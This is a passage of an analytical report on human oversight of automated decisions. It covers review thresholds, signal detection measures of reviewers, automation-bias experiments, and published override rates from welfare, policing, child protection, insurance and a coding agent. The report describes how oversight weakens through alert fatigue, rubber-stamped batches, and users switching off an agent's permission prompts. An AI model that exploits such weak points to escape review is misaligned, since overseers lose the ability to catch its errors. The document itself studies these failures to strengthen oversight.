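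Setting the threshold by financial loss works badly when the loss is small but the wrong is serious. Suppose the aid system denies applicants of one nationality a supplement of 50 euros. With L = 50, c = 0.6, f = 0.02 and k = 20, the threshold is 0.42 / 0.62 = 68 percent. A person would review such a file only if the system was at least that likely to be wrong, although discrimination by a public office is illegal whatever the amount. The office could add a sum for the violation itself, but any figure would be arbitrary.

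The alternative is a cap on certain errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends separate limits for critical errors, because a good average can hide a high rate of them. Where money estimates lack empirical support, it recommends severity classes and plain error counts instead. Franc and colleagues prove that a cap also implies a price for errors, but that price can change with circumstances. If the cost of a review doubles to 40 euros, the threshold at L = 5,000 rises from 3.9 to 4.5 percent and fewer families get a review. Under a cap, the office must keep reviewing as many files as before and find the money. The protection of a right should not weaken when reviews become more expensive, so a cap is the better choice for refusals and discrimination. The formula can then distribute the remaining staff time.

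To verify a cap on the error rate, an office must check many files, even if it finds no errors. It needs about 300 error-free files to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1 percent. At ten minutes a file, the first check takes about 50 hours and the second about 500. Files with the same origin, such as applications prepared by one advice centre, provide less evidence because they probably contain the same mistakes.

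### Thresholds that drift and thresholds that managers raise

A threshold can become wrong even if no one changes it. After rents rise, for example, a file that the system rates as 3 percent likely to be wrong may really be 8 percent likely. A software update can also change what a score means overnight. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a condition becomes more or less common after a hospital has set its thresholds. It recommends checking the share of cases that people review together with the share of true cases that the system releases without review, because a correction that lowers the review rate may look like progress even if it releases more true cases without review. The audit also counts every flagged case as a review, since a doctor still has to deal with it, so a hospital cannot report flagged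 cases as automated.

Managers may also raise the threshold to clear a backlog. Suppose the aid office, with L = 5,000 for errors in either direction, moves its threshold from 3.9 to 6.5 percent. It reviews 1,500 fewer files a month and saves 30,000 euros, the only effect of the change that appears in its accounts. If those files have an average error chance of 5 percent, they contain 75 errors. Caseworkers would have corrected 45 of these while wrongly changing about 28 correct decisions. The higher threshold therefore leads to about 16 more wrong decisions a month, with losses of about 82,500 euros.

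The higher the threshold for human review already is, the more harm a further increase usually does. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this with 114,229 old mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer. They assumed that radiologists would not read scans that the AI scored as low-risk. At a cut-off of 0.05, radiologists would have read 36 percent fewer scans and missed 30 cancers that they had in fact detected. At 0.20, they would have read 75 percent fewer and missed 141. That is one missed cancer for every 1,370 of the first 41,000 scans saved, and one for every 400 of the next 44,000.

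Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the lower cut-off would not increase the total number of missed cancers, because radiologists with fewer scans to read might find 30 percent of the tumours they now overlook in the remaining scans. They acknowledge that the true rate is unknown. At 10 percent, their figures would imply about 17 additional missed cancers.

The cut-off of 0.20 is described as mathematically optimal because it gives the highest sum of two rates, the share of cancers kept for a radiologist and the share of healthy scans removed. But the data contain 131 healthy scans for every cancer, so adding the two rates treats one missed cancer as no worse than 131 unnecessary readings. Calling the cut-off "optimal" hides the choice to accept that trade-off, which a radiologist might make but a patient probably would not.

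To protect its threshold, the aid office should write down L, c, f and k with the date and the reasons, and record the threshold in force with every decision, so that an auditor can see when it changed. The head of a department with a backlog should not be able to change the threshold alone. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that nobody should relax a threshold after seeing the test errors, and that a system does not qualify for automatic processing if no threshold meets both the error limits and the staff limits. The office would then need to hire another caseworker or stop using the system for some types of file.

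## How people respond once a case reaches them

In practice, the share of wrong outputs a caseworker corrects and the share of right ones she wrongly changes rise and fall together, but the threshold formula treats both as fixed. If she overturns refusals more readily, she corrects more wrong refusals but also approves payments to more families who have no claim. Signal detection theory measures separately how well a person can tell good cases from bad ones and how much evidence she wants before she acts.

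### Skill and readiness to act

A caseworker who checks refusals can end up in four situations.

| | The refusal is wrong | The refusal is right |
|---|---|---|
| She overturns it | Hit | False alarm |
| She lets it stand | Miss | Correct rejection |

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this scheme to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The hit rate H is the share of wrong refusals she overturns, and the false alarm rate F is the share of right ones she overturns. Two measures follow from them:

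sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.6) is 0.25 and Z(0.02) is −2.05. The caseworker in the threshold example corrected 60 percent of wrong outputs and wrongly changed 2 percent of correct ones. Her sensitivity is 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.3, and her criterion is −0.5 × (0.25 − 2.05) = 0.9. A positive criterion means she wants strong evidence before she overturns an output.

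In this example, three caseworkers have the same sensitivity but different criteria, and each reads the same 2,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong. As before, a wrong refusal costs a family 5,000 euros and a wrong grant costs the office 300 euros.

| Criterion | Wrong refusals overturned | Right refusals overturned | Loss to families | Loss to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 236 | €60,000 | €70,800 |
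| 0.9 | 60 | 38 | €200,000 | €11,400 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 8 | €320,000 | €2,400 |

The three are equally good at the job. A manager who counts only the money paid out by mistake would promote the third, while an advocate for the families would prefer the first.

Every reviewer applies a criterion, because she has to either change the result or leave it. If neither the law nor the office states one, she uses her own, and she probably couldn't say what it is. Workload and blame are both likely to move it. With a minute per file instead of ten, she can't phone an employer, so her sensitivity falls. If overturning a refusal also requires a written reason while agreeing takes one click, a busy afternoon raises her criterion as well. Blame matters because a grant she approved against the system's advice is recorded under her name, while a wrong refusal she let stand looks like the system's mistake. The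 Polish job advisers whose managers discouraged overrides had strong reason to adopt a very high criterion. After a newspaper story about an evicted family, the same pressure could lower the criterion, and the office might overturn hundreds of correct refusals in a month.

### When most alerts are false

Suppose the office buys software to find mistyped incomes, which occur in 100 of its 10,000 monthly files. The software flags 80 of those 100 files and 10 percent of the other 9,900, or 990 files. The caseworker gets 1,070 alerts, and only 80 of them, or 7.5 percent, involve a mistyped income. Checking all the alerts takes about 178 hours.

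Most alerts are false because correct files outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, even though the product finds four errors in five and wrongly flags only one correct file in ten. Catching all 100 errors would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 9.2 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 1 percent would leave 179 alerts, of which 45 percent would be real. An office choosing between two such products should therefore ask about false alarms first.

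A new caseworker has a 39 percent chance of finding nothing wrong in any of her first twelve alerts. If she then dismisses the rest unread, she will be right more than nine times in ten. This is how alert fatigue sets in, and doctors know it from software that reminds them of overdue tests or warns of drug interactions. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that American primary-care clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they got during a visit. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

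People also search differently when errors are rare. The classic experiments on this are twenty years old and did not involve AI. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. Two years later, Wolfe's group found that volunteers were still about as able to tell whether a target was there. They missed more because they had learned that the answer was nearly always "nothing there" and wanted more evidence before saying otherwise.

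Several attempts to persuade or nudge the volunteers into adopting a better criterion failed. A short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and they kept the better criterion through a long stretch when targets were rare. This suggests a second use for the planted errors in AESIA's guide. Twenty practice files at the start of a shift, half of them wrong and with the answer shown immediately after each, might reset a caseworker's criterion as well as test it. Whether this would work for someone reading payslips instead of scanning pictures is an open question.

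### Advice on the screen

The file usually reaches the caseworker with the system's answer attached. Automation bias then leads to two kinds of error, a distinction that *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), a study of biased advice in hiring, takes from older research on aviation. In an omission error, the caseworker overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation. Better triggers can reduce omission errors but do not directly reduce commission errors, which happen after she has opened the file.

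Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured commission errors in a Chinese study, *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to judge from 200 knee scans whether a ligament had torn. Nine were experts in sports medicine, 16 were in training and 15 were orthopaedic doctors from other fields. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and at least 14 days apart, which gave 8,000 pairs of readings.

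With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. The clinicians still made 290 errors, and in 132 of these, or 45.5 percent, they had been right on their own and then went wrong alongside a wrong AI. Journalists like to quote this figure, but it is a share of a small remainder. Without help the clinicians had made about 1,020 errors. The breakdown of the readings by Wang and colleagues allows a fairer comparison:

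| AI's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians wrong without the AI | Clinicians wrong with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.9% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Wrong | 9.1% | 23% | 33% |
| All | 100% | 12.8% | 3.6% |

Even the figure of 132 somewhat overstates the harm, because people change their minds about difficult scans from one fortnight to the next. In about 64 readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone got it right despite wrong advice. The net number of extra errors alongside wrong advice was therefore about 70, compared with 833 errors that right advice corrected.

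The second row matters most for an overseer, though, because her job is to catch the machine's mistakes. In that row, the clinicians did worse with the AI than without it. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the AI and its errors, so the experiment measures how far people will follow advice they trust.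 Its 30 percent error rate is little evidence of how often products on the market are wrong.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either human or AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22 percent further from the objective mark under the AI label. The label made no measurable difference when the score was too lenient. If welfare caseworkers behave the same way, they will defer to AI most when it wrongly refuses a claim. Extending the result from schoolwork to welfare is a guess, but it is one more reason to have caseworkers review refusals first.

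Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested how advice affects the criterion. They showed 290 British volunteers sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. A control group had no AI. Three groups got a recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70 percent of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other readings. The last group got only the tool. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the three groups with a recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the control group's 1.16. The group with only the tool had a criterion close to the control group's, but its members took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes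 from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. It isn't obviously bad, because volunteers with a criterion of 1.16 were rejecting many themes that were really there, and 0.82 is still cautious. Their "experts" were also members of the public who were good at word puzzles. The finding that carries over is that screen layout can shift a reviewer's criterion without changing her accuracy, so an office that tracks only accuracy won't notice.

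### Overseers who follow their own preferences

The largest experiment on this question with professionals suggests the opposite. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform well or repay. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" version left both out. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. The professionals earned money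 according to how an applicant they chose had actually done.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and neither very often. Even when one applicant scored two points better overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although following the advice every time would have earned most of them significantly more. Although they mostly ignored the advice, it changed whom they favoured. Without it, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans, while the discriminatory AI turned the preference for women into one for men.

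Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a 2019 laboratory experiment with a similar result. Participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's. Reading knee scans and choosing job applicants are very different tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. A ligament is either torn or not, and the orthopaedic doctors from other fields knew that the machine was better at spotting a tear. Choosing a colleague involves taste, and the professionals believed they could judge people better than software could. In aid decisions, checking an income is like reading the scan, while deciding whether a family's hardship counts as exceptional is closer to choosing the applicant.

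In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals talked mostly about their employer. They saw themselves as representing the company and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, but their answers fit the idea that overseers without a stated criterion use their employer's interests as one.

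### What to tell her when the system hands over a case

When a case goes to a caseworker because the system's output is uncertain, the office has to decide whether to show her that output. Wang and colleagues propose hiding it. In their data, the AI misled clinicians most when its output lay in a middle range, so they simulated withholding the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans in the riskiest range. Misleading events fell by 41.7 percent, from 132 to 77, while corrections fell by only 3.2 percent. Total errors fell by a smaller share than misleading events, from 290 to 265.

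The researchers calculated this result from existing readings rather than running a third round. They used the same readings to find the risky range and to test the idea, which makes the result look better than it should. Two of them worked for the company that makes the AI. The calculation also assumes that a clinician who gets no diagnosis from the AI behaves exactly as if there were no AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested that assumption on clinicians and found that it fails. Withholding unreliable predictions partly offset the harm that wrong predictions do to treatment decisions. But clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, missing problems that were there. Perhaps they took the abstention to mean that the system had found nothing, when it meant that the prediction was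 unreliable.

In a more encouraging earlier experiment, Bondi and colleagues (2022) had people judge wildlife photographs that an AI had handed over. The participants did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its answer. Noti and Chen (2023), as summarised in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), tailored the advice to each person. Participants first estimated the risk that a defendant would reoffend or miss court, and the software then showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than their estimate. Their predictions were better than those of people who always saw the score.

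Whether to hide AI predictions also depends on whether the human or the machine is better at the task. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) reports simulations in which suppression helped when the human outperformed the machine, while showing every prediction worked better when the machine outperformed the human. An office that has never measured its caseworkers' performance can't know which approach would work better.

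The aid office could reasonably hide the proposed outcome on deferred files and show the reason for the handover, such as "declared income 20 percent below the tax record", so that the reviewer has something to check instead of an answer to agree with. The office could also mix some of its random sample into the same queue to keep her from reading a meaning into the handover itself. Those files would need plausible reasons of their own, or she would soon recognise them.

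### Written criteria and discretion

We found no experiment that tests whether overseers do better with a written rule on when to override than with open discretion, though one may exist. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers need clear guidelines on when to override, but they base this on what people asked for and did not test any guidelines.

Before their test, Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of right and wrong diagnoses, explained the confidence levels, and stressed that they should not rely on the AI when its confidence was low. The clinicians still made AI-induced mistakes most often when the stated confidence was 25 percent. The briefing was advice rather than a rule, since nobody told them what to do instead of relying on the AI. The MASAI radiologists had a firmer instruction for the highest-risk scans, but its exception for obvious false alarms left them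 most of their discretion, and they called back only a minority of the women with those scans.

Researchers could easily test a written rule by having forty caseworkers each read the same 200 files, ten of them wrongly decided. Half would be told to "overturn if the papers show an income below the legal limit, whatever the score", and half would get Article 14's wording, which lets them overturn in any particular situation. The researchers would measure each caseworker's sensitivity and criterion, then compare how widely the criteria vary within each group. The written rule may well leave the average criterion unchanged. Its most likely benefit is that the outcome of a family's application would depend less on which caseworker reads it.

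Such a rule can keep experienced caseworkers from using their judgment. One who knows that a factory has closed can make a better decision than any instruction about income limits would produce. This is a stronger argument for letting caseworkers go beyond the rule when they have a reason, and logging that reason, than for having no rule.

### Four conditions and what a trigger can mend

Sarah Sterz and her co-authors, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce risk. They name four conditions:

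1. Causal power: she can really change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test, and so does an office where nobody acts on her objections.
2. Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what to do and when. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
3. Self-control: she can choose any available action and carry it through. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars on which nothing ever happens may defeat this, because any normal person's mind will wander.
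4. Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. So if the aid office never told the caseworker which files to open, she lacked part of the second condition, and the office can't fairly blame her for the file she left closed.

The conditions also help to sort the failures in the experiments by what a better trigger could do about them.

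| Condition | How it fails in the aid office | What a better trigger can do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The letter goes out before she sees the file; a manager reverses her overrides | Hold the letter; it can't stop the manager |
| Epistemic access: when to look | She doesn't know which of 10,000 files is doubtful | Repair most of this |
| Epistemic access: what is wrong | She opens the right file and agrees with the wrong answer | Help a little, if the alert names the conflict |
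| Self-control | She is tired, or 92 of every 100 alerts are false | Help if alerts are few and mostly real; otherwise make it worse |
| Fitting intentions | She prefers some applicants, or puts the budget first | Nothing, beyond sending her decisions to a second reader |

Most of the research on triggers, including all the work on confidence scores, concerns the second row. The knee scan and mammogram studies belong in the third row, since every participant had the relevant image open. The failures that Gaudeul and colleagues found belong in the last row. The professionals in their study overrode a fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and a better alert would only have given them more chances to do so.

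### Being "aware" of automation bias

The AI Act addresses commission errors in Article 14(4)(b), which requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, as far as they know, this is the first norm in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They could not determine from the drafting history why the legislator chose only this one. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment suffered more from the opposite problem, which the Act doesn't mention.

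Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but tiredness, workload, training and working conditions also contribute to automation bias, and the deployer controls these. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will read the paragraph as a duty to notify and put a sentence about automation bias in the instructions for use. They think the Act should require measures that make the bias less likely.

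The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants classified invented tissue samples with the help of a biased AI, and warning them reduced the bias they picked up. The tissue, the disease and the AI were all fictitious, so participants had no established habits and no patients waiting. The knee clinicians, however, had a clear warning with examples and still followed the AI where it was weakest. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but these participants relied on it as much as others relied on the fair one. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which showing people ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped, but reminding them that they were responsible for the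 final decision did not. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026) found that existing reviews mostly recommend training and education without assessing whether they work.

In signal detection theory, a warning can raise sensitivity or only move the criterion. Suppose a poster in the aid office that reads "The system is often wrong" moves a caseworker's criterion from 0.9 to 0. In the table of 2,000 refusals, she would catch 28 more wrong ones and overturn 198 more right ones. That may be a good trade, given the harm a wrong refusal does to a family, but the poster hasn't made her any better at telling the two apart. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same risk from the legal side. A provider that wants to be safe under Article 14(4)(b) has an incentive to make overseers distrust the system, and the deployer and the people it decides about then bear the consequences when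 overseers reject correct outputs. They add that the legislator may have accepted this, if it prefers human mistakes to machine ones.

Changing the task has worked better than raising awareness. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that cognitive forcing, such as making people decide before they see the AI's answer, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though participants disliked it. Explanations alone also fell short in a trial with hospital clinicians from 13 American states, summarized in JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Biased AI models made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and the usual pictures of which part of an image the AI had relied on did not undo the harm. *Check the box!* (2023), on software that preselects job applicants, found that the quality of decisions depended on how intensively people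 verified the advice. Offices can allow time for this checking.

In the aid office, deciding first would mean that the caseworker reads the papers and enters "grant" or "refuse" before she sees the score. This takes extra time on every file she reviews, so it is practical only if a trigger has already limited the number of files. Deciding first also solves a problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier raise. A caseworker who agrees with a wrong refusal may have deferred to the machine or may have reached the same wrong conclusion herself, and the office can't tell which from a single decision. If the office logs her first answer, the score and her final answer for a few hundred files, it can count how often she was right and then changed her mind.

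## How often people review and override in practice

Few organisations publish logs of this kind. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the phrase "human in the loop", still lists surveys of how often people override AI or go along with it as future work. Most of the public figures come from government offices, and the rest come from one press investigation and one AI developer. None of them shows how Article 14 works in practice, because its duties do not apply yet.

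### Permission that staff rarely use

The lowest published override rate comes from the Polish job centres in the EDPS paper's example. Their software calculated each jobseeker's profile from 24 questions and put roughly a third of people in the lowest of three profiles. This shut them out of most programmes, and they could not appeal the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. At that rate, the aid office would overturn about 12 of its 2,000 monthly refusals.

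The ministry's training material told counsellors they could change a jobseeker's profile when they sensed a discrepancy between the person's attitude and answers. That advice suits a counsellor who suspects cheating better than one who thinks the score is too harsh. Counsellors also had to type a justification for any changes, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded them all.

About half of counsellors (49.3 percent) had used the option to change a profile at least once, so counsellors evidently knew it existed. If caseloads were equal, those who used it changed about 1.2 percent of their profiles. Counsellors also had little time to form an opinion, since the average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes. Eight answers came from existing records, which left about 20 seconds for each of the other 16 questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less.

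The figure leaves out some of the influence counsellors had. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, and homelessness was not among them. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. Others made sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automated score. A counsellor who steers the answers can get the profile she wants without overriding the software, and the case is then logged as agreement.

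Spain's police have a rate nearly ten times as high, though it is still low. Their VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again, and the risk level determines how much protection she gets. Under the Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since 30 June 2025, officers may only raise the automatic level, and only when indications that the assessment form does not capture make a higher level necessary to protect the woman better. Unlike Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act, the instruction specifies the direction of a change and the type of reason for it, but officers still decide which indications count.

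The usual figure is that officers accept the VioGén score about 95 percent of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, and *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a Spanish book on the system, both take this figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita. Officials gave journalists the same figure a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). No published rate covers the 2025 rule.

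Eticas also writes that 95 percent of officers left the score alone, which is different from saying that 95 percent of scores were left alone. The two shares can differ widely. In the Polish data, nearly half the counsellors had changed a profile, but over 99 percent of profiles were left unchanged. Eticas had no access to the system's data, and the ministry never took up its offer of a free internal audit. Eticas also points out that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped to develop it.

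The ministry is much more precise about when police must reassess a case. If nothing new happens, officers must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30 days. A new complaint or a breach of a protection measure triggers a fresh assessment with the full form. These are proper triggers, and an auditor could check compliance from the dates alone.

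### A default that supervisors often reject

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagree with their software far more often. When someone reports suspected neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the report from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. Under the current protocols, the software preselects an investigation if the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household. It preselects closing the report if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

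Staff can reject one default more easily than the other. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) finds that they need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report, but no approval to investigate a low-risk one. The county has therefore made the more dangerous mistake harder to commit. The aid office would do the same by reading refusals and only sampling grants.

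*Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) reports in a footnote that staff followed the preselected investigation in 61 percent of flagged reports from December 2016 to November 2018 and rejected it in 39 percent. The county's 2024 review cites an earlier study in which supervisors overrode the tool in about a quarter of flagged reports. The review does not reconcile the two figures, which may cover different periods or use different definitions. Both rates cover only flagged reports, whereas the Polish and Spanish rates cover all outputs. Override rates will usually be higher among flagged cases, because flags for rare events produce many false alarms.

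Staff may also disagree more because they know things the score leaves out. The tool uses county records, while the screener hears what the caller reports. The county's review summarises interviews in which screeners described building a causal story from the allegations and then deciding whether to rely on the score.

In the tool's first year, a software fault caused it to display some wrong scores, which accidentally created a test of staff judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff decisions matched the correct scores, which nobody had seen, better than the displayed ones. This is a good sign, and one of the few pieces of field evidence against Green's view that people cannot oversee government algorithms. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the fault affected a small fraction of reports and that the displayed score was generally close to the true one, so staff had few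 large errors to catch.

It is harder to say whether the overrides were right. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the county had always followed the score, the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children would have been about 20 percentage points, compared with 9 in practice. Rittenhouse and colleagues call that exercise purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people. They compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and find that it narrowed the racial gap among reports with the same score by 46 percent. Two of the three researchers built the tool. Both findings could be right, because the studies use different baselines.

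The county gives staff wide discretion, and they use it differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners persistently sent reports to investigation at higher rates. Some screeners also told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required. The same complaint came up in Poland, where the override rate was far lower.

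### What changes when policy names the occasion

The same county allows a rare comparison between required reviews and reviews that staff choose. Before deciding on a report, staff can send someone to the home for a "field screen". After the county adopted the tool, its policy required a field screen if the household had a child under four, if the children were home-schooled, or if the family had been the subject of four or more reports in two years without an investigation. Staff could also order one whenever they needed more information.

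The county received about 1,000 eligible reports a month and sent about 10 percent to the field screening unit. Staff cited a child under four in 82 percent of these cases and a wish for more information in 16 percent, which makes roughly 82 visits a month under the age rule and 16 by choice. They hardly ever used the other two rules, presumably because the events those rules covered were rare or hard to spot. Staff would have visited some of the small children anyway, so the age rule did not necessarily cause all 82 visits.

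The best comparison for overrides comes from US federal probation. Officers use a questionnaire, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which sorts people under supervision into four levels by their risk of rearrest. Officers can change the level in two ways. A policy override applies to groups listed in national policy, such as sex offenders, persistently violent offenders and people with severe mental illness. A discretionary override rests on the officer's own reasons.

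Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016, *Federal Probation*) found that officers overrode about one in ten assessments. Most of these were policy overrides, largely for sex offenders. The questionnaire often places sex offenders at a low level because it predicts rearrest for any offence. By naming this group, the policy concentrated overrides on people whom officers might otherwise have left at the level the questionnaire gave them.

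Almost all the overrides raised the level. This is unsurprising for the policy type, because the list contains only people whom officials worry about. Officers with a free choice have similar reasons to raise the level, since supervising someone too closely rarely makes the news. To get overrides in both directions, a policy would probably also have to list reasons to lower the level, such as several years of stable work and no arrests.

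The overrides did not improve accuracy. People whom officers moved to a higher risk level were later rearrested at rates closer to those of their original level than the new one. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) also found no improvement. In Ontario, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) found that overrides made a general risk tool less accurate at predicting reoffending, particularly for sex offenders.

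However, rearrest for any offence may be the wrong test for a policy override. Officials probably want closer supervision of sex offenders because a new sexual offence would be so harmful, even if it is unlikely. In the threshold formula, they have raised L, the loss from an error, without changing p, its probability. Judging such an override by its predictions is like judging the aid office's rule on refusals by whether refusals contain more errors than grants. Closer supervision also affects rearrests, since it may prevent some offences and reveal others.

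A discretionary override is easier to judge by its predictive accuracy, because the officer usually claims to know something about the person that the questionnaire missed. But comparing discretionary and policy overrides cannot isolate the policy's effect, because they concern different people. Researchers would need to compare similar offenders in districts with and without the policy.

### Everything reviewed, in seconds

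A precise duty to review every case can still produce almost no review. Many American states require a doctor to be involved before a health insurer refuses to pay for care it considers medically unnecessary. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal documents that the insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments for it. The software passed mismatches to company doctors, who signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

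That adds up to 100 hours of reading. At ten minutes a claim, it would have taken 50,000 hours. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the process speeds up payment for routine tests and does not use AI. But the doctors' role is much the same even if the software is simple, and nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The report did not give an override rate, but at that speed even 2 percent would have been hard to explain.

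A similar pattern appears with coding agents, where no law requires human review. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user for permission before it changes files or runs many kinds of commands. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93 percent of these requests.

Many users turn the approval requests off. In its study of agent autonomy from the month before, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They reviewed fewer actions in advance and relied more on stepping in when something looked wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it, so much of the human involvement began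 with the agent's questions.

Anthropic interprets this as a sensible shift in how people oversee agents, and it may be one. But the figures compare different users rather than the same people over time, and they don't measure how many harmful actions got past users who had switched off the requests.

| System | When staff should depart from it | What happened | Source and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
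| Polish jobseeker profiles | On a mismatch between attitude and answers; written reason | 0.58% of profiles changed | Ministry figures in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska; steering of answers invisible |
| VioGén, Spain | Upwards only, on indications outside the form (2025 rule) | About 5% changed | 2014 publication and officials; nothing on the 2025 rule |
| Allegheny, high-risk reports | At staff discretion; supervisor must approve closing | 39% rejected, or about a quarter in an earlier study | Allegheny County Department of Human Services; flagged reports only |
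| US federal probation | For listed groups, or at discretion with reasons | About 10% changed, nearly all upwards | Cohen and colleagues; rearrest may be the wrong yardstick |
| Cigna claim refusals | Doctor's judgement on each claim | 1.2 seconds per claim; no override rate | ProPublica, from internal documents; Cigna disputes it |
| Claude Code permission requests | At the user's choice | 7% not approved | Anthropic, about its own product |

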